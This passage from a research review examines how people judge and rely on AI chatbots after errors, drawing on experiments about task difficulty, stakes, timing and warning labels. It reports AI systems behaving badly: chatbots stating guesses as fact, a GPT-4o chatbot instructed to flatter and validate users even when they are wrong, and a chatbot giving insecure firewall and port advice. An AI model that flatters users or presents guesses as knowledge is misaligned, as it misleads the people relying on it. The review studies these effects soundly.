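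Labels can also distort comparisons between machines and people. Some experiments had found that people avoid algorithms, and others that people prefer their advice. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, produced both results by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm, and traced the difference to which adviser seemed more expert. A finding that people are harder on machines may therefore depend on whether the study made the machine sound like a specialist or a beginner.

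An experiment from the 1990s, cited in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), supports the view that reputation protects a system when it errs. People agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human, even after they had seen the system make a mistake.

### Paying to use a tool that has made errors

Participants risk nothing when they give ratings, so ratings may not show what people would do with something at stake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 adults in the United States paid for the chance to use an AI tool after watching it make errors.

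The tool turned written instructions into diagrams like those used in project planning. Participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams. Each time, they saw a sketch and a prompt supposedly written by someone else, and earned 10 cents if they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams. The failures were on the simplest diagrams in half the conditions and on the most complex in the other half. Participants then saw a summary screen of the results.

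Next, participants saw new sketches and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from a prompt they wrote. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each sketch, the computer drew a price at random. Participants who had bid at least that much got to use the tool and paid the random price rather than their bid. Everyone else paid nothing and could not use the tool for that sketch.

This procedure gives people a reason to bid what the chance is worth to them. Suppose someone thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes an attempt worth 30 cents on average. If they bid only 20 cents, they miss the chance to buy it for 25, and if they bid 40, they could have to pay 35. The bid therefore measures reliance in a way that doesn't depend on how people interpret words such as "trust".

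| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of an attempt at the success rate just seen |
|---|---|---|
| One | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| Three | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| Five | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell as errors increased, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. The reaction was mild compared with the fall in the value of an attempt, which the last column gives as the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. Between one error and five, that value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents.

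Participants may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, or disliked the risk of losing money. They may also have had firm opinions about AI tools before they started. If they bid exactly what they thought an attempt was worth, the earlier formula implies that those opinions carried as much weight as about 23 observations, more than twice as many as the experiment had given them. On that reading, a few errors change people's minds slowly because their earlier opinions carry more weight.

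In the experiment, failures on simple diagrams did not put people off significantly more than failures on complex ones, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones (p = 0.161). Seeing several errors instead of one did not widen the gap. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect could still exist.

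Participants rated their expectations of AI before and after the tasks, using statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". These ratings fell more after failures on easy tasks than after failures on hard ones (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones, but people with more exposure to the subject did not.

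Anthis and colleagues suggest that users mind strange errors less when the errors follow a clear pattern. People don't fault a calculator for being unable to write a letter, for example. In this experiment, a participant could quickly learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams. They might then sensibly bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, which would leave the average bid across all the sketches unchanged.

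People paid more for the more capable tool, which failed once in ten attempts rather than five times. But each participant saw only one tool, and its errors were the only evidence of its capability, so the results don't show whether the same failure would lower bids more for a highly regarded tool than for a poorly regarded one.

### Easy and hard mistakes

Task difficulty matters when people judge capable systems because these systems often fail at things people find simple. Researchers call this pattern a "jagged frontier", where a model can do very well on a task most people find hard and fail on one most find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, mention that ChatGPT passed a business school exam in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

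A failure on an easy task can be stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure on a hard one. Suppose a strong model fails 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, while a weak model fails 30% and 80%. A user who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be strong or weak sees it fail a question. The chance that the model is strong drops from 50% to 33% if the question was hard, and to about 6% if it was easy. This reasoning is sound only if questions that are easy for people are also easy for the model.

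Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect ChatGPT 3.5 to do better on problems that humans find easier, using 414 problems from international school mathematics tests. Participants predicted that it would solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. The model solved 82% of the problems overall, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no better on those that people found easy.

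In the next part, participants estimated the chance that the model had solved a hard problem, learned how it had done on a different problem, and revised their estimate. According to the regression, their estimates fell about 5 percentage points more after the model failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. The difference was about 11 points when participants judged a randomly chosen person instead, but only 114 participants saw a human fail, too few to show that people treat humans and ChatGPT differently in this respect.

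Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some misunderstandings were more natural than others. For example, someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it or, less naturally, on baby food.

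The stranger misunderstandings lowered participants' estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the natural ones did, and lowered trust by 75% more. At the end, participants chose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. Among those who had seen strange errors, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. That is roughly 6 people and 15 people, too few for a reliable comparison. Most of Dewey's answers are good, so the parents who gave up on it because of how its errors looked lost a useful service.

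An easy error can also do more damage because people notice it. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences in which shoppers described a laptop or a jacket, each labelled as one or the other. A request for pockets and a hood clearly describes a jacket, but "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could describe either. Three groups of 45 people each saw labels with 8 errors, so the true accuracy was always 73%, and the groups differed only in which sentences were mislabelled.

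| Where the eight errors were | Perceived accuracy | Overall rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 5.29 |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 5.49 |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 5.87 |

Participants also said whether they agreed with each label, which shows which errors they noticed. When the errors were on easy sentences, people agreed with 21% of the labels on those sentences, close to the 20% that were correct. When the errors were on impossible sentences, people agreed with 67% of the labels on those sentences, although again only 20% were correct. Some said they accepted the label when in doubt. Much of the difference in perceived accuracy therefore comes from missed errors, not from harsher judgement of the errors people noticed.

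Papenmeier and colleagues never told participants whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so the effect didn't require any particular belief about AI. They also found that a flawless set of labels seemed less accurate to participants when it included ambiguous sentences than when every sentence was easy. Participants had marked some correct labels as wrong. Similarly, a chatbot with more knowledge than its user looks mistaken whenever it correctly contradicts something the user believes.

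Both effects become stronger when users seldom learn the right answer. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with little information about a model's performance judged it by whether it agreed with them on cases where they felt sure. Chatbot users mostly feel sure about easy questions. A user who catches a false answer about their home town may have accepted several false answers about tax law that week.

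These results are compatible with the equal bids in the diagram experiment. Participants there saw each success and failure and then a summary, so hard errors couldn't go unnoticed. That removes the effect Papenmeier and colleagues measured, but leaves the inference from an easy failure to low ability, which Dreyfuss and Raux found in people's estimates and Anthis and colleagues found in their stated expectations. It is less certain whether this inference affects behaviour, since it changed which link parents chose but not how much people bid. This may be because the failures on simple diagrams formed a clear pattern, whereas a parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food can't tell what will go wrong next.

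People also tend to expect a system that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes a survey with nearly 19,000 examples from 79 tasks, in which people judged whether a person or a language model that had got one question right or wrong would answer a related one correctly. Their predictions were much less accurate for language models than for people. Seeing a model solve hard problems can therefore lead people to wrongly expect it to solve easy ones.

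A less human presentation may reduce the problem. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people each decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI system. The AI system did better on one type of problem and the human on the other. When the AI system had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using the AI system for both types. When it was presented as a nameless "black box", 15% did, and more people made the best choice for each type.

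### Whether a more intelligent chatbot gets more blame

None of these experiments measured blame. The closest evidence is about whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine either a person called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. In one study, 695 participants were told that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when described as highly intelligent.

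In a second study with 739 participants, Tom or OmegaAI started with little of one of these traits and gained a lot of it through a scientific breakthrough. A sudden gain in intelligence raised expectations of morality more for OmegaAI than for Tom, and also made OmegaAI seem more trustworthy.

The researchers then distinguished moral competence, which is understanding moral rules and foreseeing harm, from moral motivation, which is wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Competence plausibly requires intelligence, which they defined narrowly as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. Participants still thought that a more intelligent agent would have stronger moral motivation, and the effect was larger for the AI system (d = 1.07) than for the human (d = 0.56). Many AI safety researchers reject this inference. They hold that a highly intelligent system can have almost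 any goal, a view they call the orthogonality thesis.

These beliefs can have opposite effects on how a user judges a chatbot's false answer. A user who credits an advanced chatbot with good motives may see an honest mistake where they would otherwise suspect a lie. But the same user also thinks the chatbot understands the harm a false answer can do, so they may think it should have checked. Myers and Everett described no errors to their participants, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

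Comparisons between humans and machines also don't show whether people blame a more capable chatbot more than a less capable one for the same error. People may already hold any chatbot, however capable, to a stricter standard than an airport employee. The results on trust are mixed even when the human and the machine are equally able. About half the participants in the experiments by Kneer, Loi and Christen trusted the two equally. In two of the studies by Myers and Everett, participants trusted the human more overall, though in one of them they trusted the highly intelligent OmegaAI about as much as the human.

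*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) varied what users were told about the ability of a chatbot that made errors, but its chatbot users were simulated. The language model Gemini played novices and experts who put factual, ethical and creative questions to a chatbot that answered some of them incorrectly. Some of these simulated users had read that the chatbot's reasoning was far better than a human's. On a five-point scale, this statement raised the novices' trust from 3.50 to 4.45 and lowered the experts' from 2.05 to 1.35.

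Those figures are a language model's guesses about human reactions. Chua and colleagues also recruited 32 real people, but they played the strategy game StarCraft II rather than asking a chatbot questions. They were split across three skill levels and three conditions, so each average comes from about three or four players. Novices and experts trusted the opponent most when they knew it was superhuman, but intermediate players did not. The researchers also report that the simulated players rated the opponent as far more hostile than real players did. The study suggests that expertise may matter, but it does not show how people judge a chatbot's false statements.

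No study found so far has shown real people the same false statement from a more capable and a less capable chatbot. Yin and colleagues come closest. They varied a model's stated accuracy and, across experiments, its observed accuracy, but the model only predicted the outcome of dates. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary a chatbot's real track record and whether its latest answer is false, then measure blame as well as confidence before and after the answer. Without a group that sees a correct answer, a low rating of an advanced chatbot could reflect a dislike of advanced chatbots rather than the error.

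### Capable models that guess

People's expectations may also not match how current models perform. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* reports a representative survey about automated decisions. Respondents thought these systems made fewer errors than they do, and were willing to accept even fewer. If people are equally optimistic about chatbots, they will often encounter errors they did not expect.

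A model's knowledge doesn't determine how readily it guesses. A model that answers most questions correctly could still guess whenever it lacks the answer, while a weaker model could respond "I don't know".

The number of false answers a model gives doesn't show how readily it guesses. Suppose one model knows the answer to 900 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, giving 50 false answers. Another knows only 400 and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest, giving 60. The second model is far more willing to admit ignorance but still gives more false answers because it knows less.

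Users who hear only that a chatbot is "advanced" can't tell whether it usually guesses or usually indicates uncertainty when it lacks an answer. Presenting a guess such as "Gate 42" as fact violates both the knowledge norm and the good-reasons norm, and a model that guesses on most questions it can't answer does this routinely. If a model usually indicates when it lacks the information, its users learn to expect that a plain answer is based on information it has. A traveller who gets a wrong gate from such a model has more reason to be surprised, and had less reason to check the departure board.

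## How the stakes and the timing of an error change the judgement

Suppose a chatbot sends two travellers to gate 42 when their flight leaves from gate 17. One is going on holiday and could take the next flight an hour later. The other is on the way to an operation that the hospital can't postpone. The second traveller has more to lose from the same false answer. The stakes of an answer are what someone could lose if it were false, even if it turns out to be true.

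Severity is how wrong or dangerous the answer itself is. Answering "gate 42" is a more severe error if that gate is in another terminal than if it is across the hall from gate 17. Harm is what actually happens as a result of the error. The traveller with the operation may see the departure board in time and lose nothing, while the holidaymaker misses the flight.

Researchers often vary one aspect of the stakes and draw conclusions about another. An experiment may vary severity by having people imagine a battlefield and see an alarming mistake, but the participants have nothing at stake. Kneer's hotel experiment varied the outcome, and people blamed the receptionist less when the intended falsehood happened to be true. But more harm doesn't always change the judgement. In the bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people gave the human with an AI teammate the same share of the responsibility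 whether the harm was serious or minor.

When the stakes are high, people have more reason to check a chatbot's answer before acting on it. They may also condemn the chatbot more afterwards for an error they missed. The checking can hide this harsher judgement, because people who check catch some errors before any harm is done, and people who didn't check may blame themselves.

### Whether high stakes make people more careful

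Many users say they are more careful when an answer matters. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of LLM users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% trusted LLMs slightly less and 31% much less. Some respondents trusted a chatbot for one purpose but not another. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

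In that survey, 11% described adjusting their trust in this way, and 25% said they decide whether to check an answer based on the possible consequences of an error. These figures come mostly from open questions, so others may do the same but not have mentioned it. Some answers were also inconsistent, with a few people saying they always check but then admitting that they accept the chatbot's summaries uncritically. The survey also lowered some participants' trust by showing them an example of a hallucination, so the 31% partly reflects that example rather than everyday experience.

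*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied what people do when a wrong answer costs them money. In three experiments, about 2,500 people in the United States answered six hard questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could answer "I don't know". Half could also see advice that the researchers had collected beforehand from a language model, and this advice was nearly always wrong.

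Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know". The others had no money at stake. The table covers only people who could see the AI's advice, and each arrow runs from the group with no money at stake to the group with money at stake.

| Experiment | Requests for advice (out of 6) | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
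|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.44 → 4.93 | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Second, with reminders of the payments | 5.27 → 4.53 | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Third, with advice shown automatically | – | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

People with money at stake asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers. Because the false advice was the same in both groups, the difference must come from how people used it. But even with money at stake, they answered about four questions in five incorrectly. People with money at stake but no AI advice answered "I don't know" between 21% and 41% of the time.

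The stakes may have had so little effect because participants were confident in their answers. A penalty for errors gives people little reason to hold back an answer when they don't suspect an error. Under these payments, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the first experiment, people with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If that rating is treated as a probability, they could expect to gain about 5 cents per question, but they lost about 6 cents.

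The stakes were also tiny, since nobody could win or lose more than 60 cents. Participants followed the advice less often, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they looked the answers up elsewhere, so we don't know whether they checked it more.

Higher stakes had the opposite effect in an experiment on image diagnosis. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people check 40 pictures of imaginary creatures for a bone disease, with suggestions from an AI system that was wrong about 12 of them. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and could lose a bonus of £4.50, while the other read that it was mild and could lose £1.50.

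The group with more at stake spent longer on each picture but accepted more of the wrong suggestions (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect). Both groups reported about the same trust in the system.

Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own diagnosis deferred to the AI system under pressure. With the film questions, people could avoid deferring by saying "I don't know" without penalty, but the diagnosis task required them to choose between "healthy" and "diseased". However, the sample was small. Both groups also gave the task's importance a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the supposedly low stakes may not have felt low.

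People can follow wrong advice even when the subject is serious. Across the four chatbot identities that Wadhwa and colleagues tested, health workers followed 84.7% of the correct advice on clear questions, but also 58.7% of the wrong advice. They were judging sample conversations, though, and might have been more careful with a real patient.

### How stakes change what people find acceptable

People can become warier of an answer when more depends on it, even if nothing is wrong with it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 US adults rate advice to fictional people about decisions such as paying off credit card debt or buying travel insurance, some of which had larger or longer-lasting consequences than others. The advice imitated the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online community, but the recommendation for each decision stayed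 the same.

Kapadia and colleagues found that high stakes increased participants' concern about AI advice by 0.44 standard deviations. Trust fell by 0.11 and willingness to follow the advice by 0.16, both small effects. The researchers had checked the original AI advice for accuracy, so participants were not reacting to planted errors.

If people judge a false answer more harshly when the stakes are high, this general wariness may be part of the reason. The measure of concern also combined ratings of how misleading the advice was and how likely it was to cause financial harm. A decision about a large sum carries more financial risk whatever the adviser says, so the increase in concern doesn't show that people thought the advice was less honest. The high-stakes and low-stakes decisions also differed in subject.

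Participants were 0.29 standard deviations less concerned when an established financial principle could settle whether the advice was good. A chatbot's answer about a departure gate is also easy to check, because the airport displays the right one. Many answers about health or money matter more and are harder to check.

Stakes also affect whether people think it is acceptable for a machine to lie. Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Robot Do?*, asked 82 people about four situations. In two dangerous situations, a robot helped an older adult sort pills or taught a child to swim. In the other two, the robot played a game with an older adult or a child and could let them win by playing badly or ignoring a broken rule.

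Most participants opposed lying in the dangerous situations. When they explained their answers, 74% insisted on the truth about the pills and 70% on the truth in the swimming lesson. For the game with the older adult, 39% thought deception was always acceptable and 32% thought it depended on the circumstances. Some said the game had no serious consequences and the older adult should have fun.

People didn't accept every low-stakes deception. When the child made a poor move, 54% said the robot should not lose on purpose if the child was calm, and 52% said the same if the child was frustrated. One objection was that children don't learn to play if the robot lets them win. Losing on purpose once does the child little harm, but doing it over many games could hold back the child's learning.

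The situations differed in the kind of deception as well as the danger, and the answers may partly reflect that. Playing badly is a milder deception than giving someone false information about their pills. The results from Rogers and colleagues fit the approval that Rosero and colleagues found for the robot that lied to spare Maria pain, since that lie put nobody in physical danger. But Rogers and colleagues asked only about deliberate deception, and they count hallucinations as errors, so their results don't show how people judge a chatbot that gets a dose wrong by mistake.

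### A severe error at the beginning or the end

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested how the severity and timing of a single error affect trust. Their 364 participants reviewed 14 images that an AI system had labelled. Some imagined they were military operators looking for threats, and others imagined they were moderating social media for teenagers. After each image, they learned whether the label was correct.

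The system made one mistake for most participants and none for the rest. The mistake was always a false alarm about something harmless, and it came first, last or at a random point. The researchers chose the images using ratings from a separate group of 117 people, who had judged possible mistakes as severe or not. The study had 16 groups, covering two settings, two levels of severity and four timings, counting no mistake as one. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 5, with the two settings combined.

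| | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A minor error made little difference to trust, whenever it came. A severe error lowered trust, most of all when it came last. The effect of timing depended on severity (p = 0.005), but this result is less secure than it looks, because the interaction was no longer significant when the researchers left out the groups that saw no error (p = 0.08). The averages for the two no-error groups also differ by 0.14 points, so small gaps in the table mean little.

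People seem to give a system's latest result more weight, so their opinion depends on the order of its successes and failures as well as the number. This can be reasonable if a late error suggests that the system has got worse, which can happen when a chatbot's developer keeps changing it. An early error also leaves time for the system's reputation to recover. One participant who had seen the error first said, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

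Freel and colleagues conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting than on social media, but their results don't establish a difference between the two. Compared with seeing no error, seeing a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and by 0.55 points on social media, where the fall was not statistically significant. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so a real fall of 0.55 points could easily have missed significance. Trust did not differ significantly between the settings overall, and the setting did not significantly change how severity and timing worked together (p = 0.58).

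Kneer, Loi and Christen also found that people's trust in equally able AI systems and humans varied across the five areas they studied. But areas such as medicine and finance differ in much more than what people can lose, so setting is an imperfect substitute for stakes.

Some statements in the trust questionnaire concerned competence, but others concerned danger, such as "It is risky to interact with" the device. A participant could therefore think the system as accurate as before and still give it a lower trust score after a false alarm that might have led to deaths. One participant commented, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

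Several of these results may not carry over to chatbots. The participants learned the correct label every time, whereas chatbot users often never find out that an answer was false. Unlike a classifier, which only gives a label, a chatbot can explain its answer, defend it or apologise. A conversation also has no fixed last answer, because a user who notices an error can ask another question. The experiment included only false alarms, and people may judge missed dangers very differently. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly tells that a mushroom is poisonous misses a meal, but someone it wrongly tells that a mushroom is safe could die.

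Earlier robot experiments found conflicting effects of timing. Freel and colleagues cite one in which a failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than an earlier failure, and another in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning. People can give up on a machine after an early error, but an error at the end leaves it no time to regain their trust. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people have to keep using the machine.

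### A severe failure after a mild one

When a system fails more than once, people may judge each failure by comparing it with the previous one. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six shape puzzles with a robot arm. The first puzzle went smoothly. During the second, fourth and sixth, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick up a piece and carried on as if holding it. A third of the participants saw the same kind of failure three times, and the others saw all three kinds.

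Participants considered freezing the mildest failure and the other two about equally severe. Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. Later ratings depended on the severity of both the latest failure and the one before it. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that trust fell more sharply when a failure followed a mild one. They think a mild failure leads people to expect only small problems, so a severe one then shocks them.

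The data support part of this explanation. The severity of the previous failure significantly affected trust, but this effect did not differ significantly by whether the next failure was mild or severe (p = 0.19). A mild failure may therefore make any later failure look worse, but the experiment doesn't establish that a mild failure followed by a severe one is especially damaging. The previous failure's severity did not significantly affect how intelligent the robot seemed.

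After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds of failure thought the robot less intelligent than people who had seen the same kind twice. The difference had disappeared by the third failure, and trust did not differ significantly at either point. People may attribute a repeated failure to one faulty part but take two different failures as a sign that more is wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that is always wrong about airport gates might seem more competent than one that is wrong about a gate and then about a visa.

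The robot's failures were mostly easy to see, but a user may never notice a chatbot's mild error, and an unnoticed error can't change what the user expects next. Of the robot's failures, the misplaced puzzle piece was the most like a false answer, because it misled some people about the puzzle. One said it "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong".

Participants also judged severity partly by what the robot did next. They tended to call the misplaced piece or the failed grip severe when the robot ignored the error, and mild when the robot acknowledged and corrected it. Researchers who rate severity beforehand, as Freel and colleagues did, can't account for the robot's response.

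Two people in a pilot for the cybersecurity study by Lit and colleagues illustrate how the order of good and bad advice might affect trust in a chatbot. One got poor directions for finding a setting, then bad advice about passwords, and said that their trust was "shattered" and that they no longer trusted the chatbot at all. The other first got good advice about passwords and locking the screen. When the chatbot then gave bad advice about antivirus software, this person followed it and was glad of "a straight answer".

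The second person also knew little about antivirus software, so the good start may not be the reason. If it was, the effect of a late error may depend on whether the user notices it. Freel and colleagues told their participants about every error, and a severe late one lowered trust the most. But a user who has relaxed after several good answers may miss a late error and think no worse of the chatbot.

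### The same false answer with more or less to lose

Marcoccia and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the stakes, because they kept the false answers the same and changed only what people could lose. But they measured whether people used the advice, not whether people blamed the AI or thought it should have admitted ignorance. There seems to be no equivalent experiment that uses the same false chatbot answer for more and less serious medical, legal or financial decisions.

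Studies that compare serious and trivial questions usually change the answer as well as the stakes. In an experiment with 1,502 adults in the United States, described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, participants read low-risk advice about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and high-risk advice about a different health problem. People might judge the two differently because they already have opinions about eggs, rather than because the risks differ. The kind of error can also change with the subject. This matters because Ashktorab and colleagues found that people were more willing to keep using a chatbot after a factual slip than after an invented reference.

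An experiment could use one false statement to test whether people respond to the stakes of an error or to the harm it causes. Suppose a chatbot says that a pharmacy is open until eight when it closes at six. One customer wants shampoo, and another needs insulin that evening. In some versions of the story, the customer finds another pharmacy open, so the error does no harm. In others, the customer goes without. If participants condemn the chatbot more for misleading the customer who needs insulin, even when that customer gets it elsewhere, they are responding to the stakes. If they do so only when the customer goes without, they are responding to the harm. Other participants would read a control version in which the pharmacy is open until eight.

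## Whether a bad judgement changes how much people rely on the chatbot

People rely less on a chatbot when they keep learning that its answers were wrong, but a low opinion of it often has little effect on whether they accept its next answer. A traveller sent to the wrong gate, for example, may call the chatbot useless and still ask it about baggage rules the next morning. This matters because false answers would do limited harm if users soon turned away from a chatbot that misled them.

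### Four responses to a false answer

After the chatbot gives the wrong gate, the traveller could stop using it, check its answers more often, use it only for some questions, or carry on as before. The reasonable choice depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, how serious an error would be and how much effort checking takes.

Suppose going to the wrong gate delays the traveller by 30 minutes and checking the departure board takes two. If the chatbot is wrong about one gate in ten, a traveller who doesn't check loses three minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. If it is wrong about one in fifty, the average loss is 36 seconds and checking isn't worthwhile.

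| Response | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Another source is more accurate and takes no more effort |
| Checking more | An unchecked answer costs more, on average, than a check |
| Using it only for some questions | Its errors are concentrated in one subject, such as gates |
| Carrying on unchanged | Errors are rare or cheap, and one more hardly changes the estimate of its accuracy |

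Continuing to use the chatbot's answers without checking them can therefore be reasonable, even after an error. Someone who believes that the chatbot is right 98% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen 100 of its answers, should lower that estimate to 97% after one error. Using an unchecked answer then loses them about 53 seconds on average, which is still less time than a check takes. They can be annoyed about the lost half hour and sensibly change nothing. Checking becomes worthwhile if the next wrong gate could make them miss an operation.

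More than half of the ChatGPT users surveyed by Zhan and colleagues kept using it after it gave them misleading answers. Those who used it less may have avoided only the subjects it got wrong, or asked it less about everything.

### Whether people who distrust a chatbot check it more

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and nearly all frequent chatbot users. Only 37% agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers, and 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. But people who trusted the chatbot less were no more likely to say they checked (r = 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean checking falls steadily as trust rises).

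This result is weaker than it looks. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may overstate how often they check. When Pyae left out five participants who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, which is not statistically significant but is in the expected direction.

Recorded behaviour supports the usual assumption better. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who trusted the chatbot more were significantly less likely to check its answers against other sources. People who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they read, so we can miss a useful change in behaviour if we only count checks.

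Other studies find that opinion and behaviour are related, though not closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI system followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), which accounts for about 18% of the variation between participants in how often they did so. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people's trust in the chatbot's competence predicted how much the chatbot changed their decisions. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid less for a tool after seeing it make more errors.

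Many people are selective about what they check. Pyae's participants were most likely to say they always checked facts (68%), numbers (52%) and work-related answers (48%), while 37% said they always checked creative ideas. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. Choosing what to check by subject can be a sensible way to save effort, but people who do this will seem inconsistent in a study that compares one general rating of trust with one general rating of checking.

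### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Researchers can test whether a worse opinion of a chatbot reduces its influence by changing people's opinion of it while keeping the chatbot the same. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, using a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong.

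In this preregistered experiment, 2,610 people each sent a chatbot eight messages about a real conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The first stated only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third gave the same warning and added that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

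The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two warnings changed people's answers compared with no label.

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
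| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one's own behaviour was right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the effects in the first four rows are statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

The contrast is less sharp than the conclusion suggests. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are small and nearly the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the results ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they had been right, the margin of error includes improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so neither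 warning meets that condition. For the intention to repair the relationship, only the warning about harms meets it. The experiment shows that these warnings are weak, but not that they change people's opinions of the chatbot without changing its influence on them.

The warnings did reduce participants' stated intention to use the chatbot again, but nobody checked whether they came back. A worse opinion of a chatbot might therefore make people consult it less often without reducing how much it sways them when they do.

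Flattery also differs from a wrong gate number because the chatbot was giving an opinion about the user's behaviour, and the user had reasons to want that opinion to be true. Participants had also read a general warning instead of catching the chatbot in an error. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether warnings about hallucinations have the same limits. The hallucination warning that Nahar and colleagues tested lowered people's ratings of false answers but left likes and shares about the same.

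### Following advice despite doubts

In the cybersecurity study by Lit and colleagues, where the chatbot gave bad advice on the last two tasks, participants formed their own doubts.

Participants followed the chatbot's bad advice in 16 of the 30 tasks where it gave any. The researchers report a trust level for 28 of those tasks, and participants distrusted the chatbot in 17 of them, so some participants acted on advice they doubted. One followed firewall instructions that weakened the computer's protection, and wrote that they had "little confidence in their correctness". They explained, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions". Another opened two risky network ports on the chatbot's advice, then said that a chatbot could not be trusted to help an average person secure a computer.

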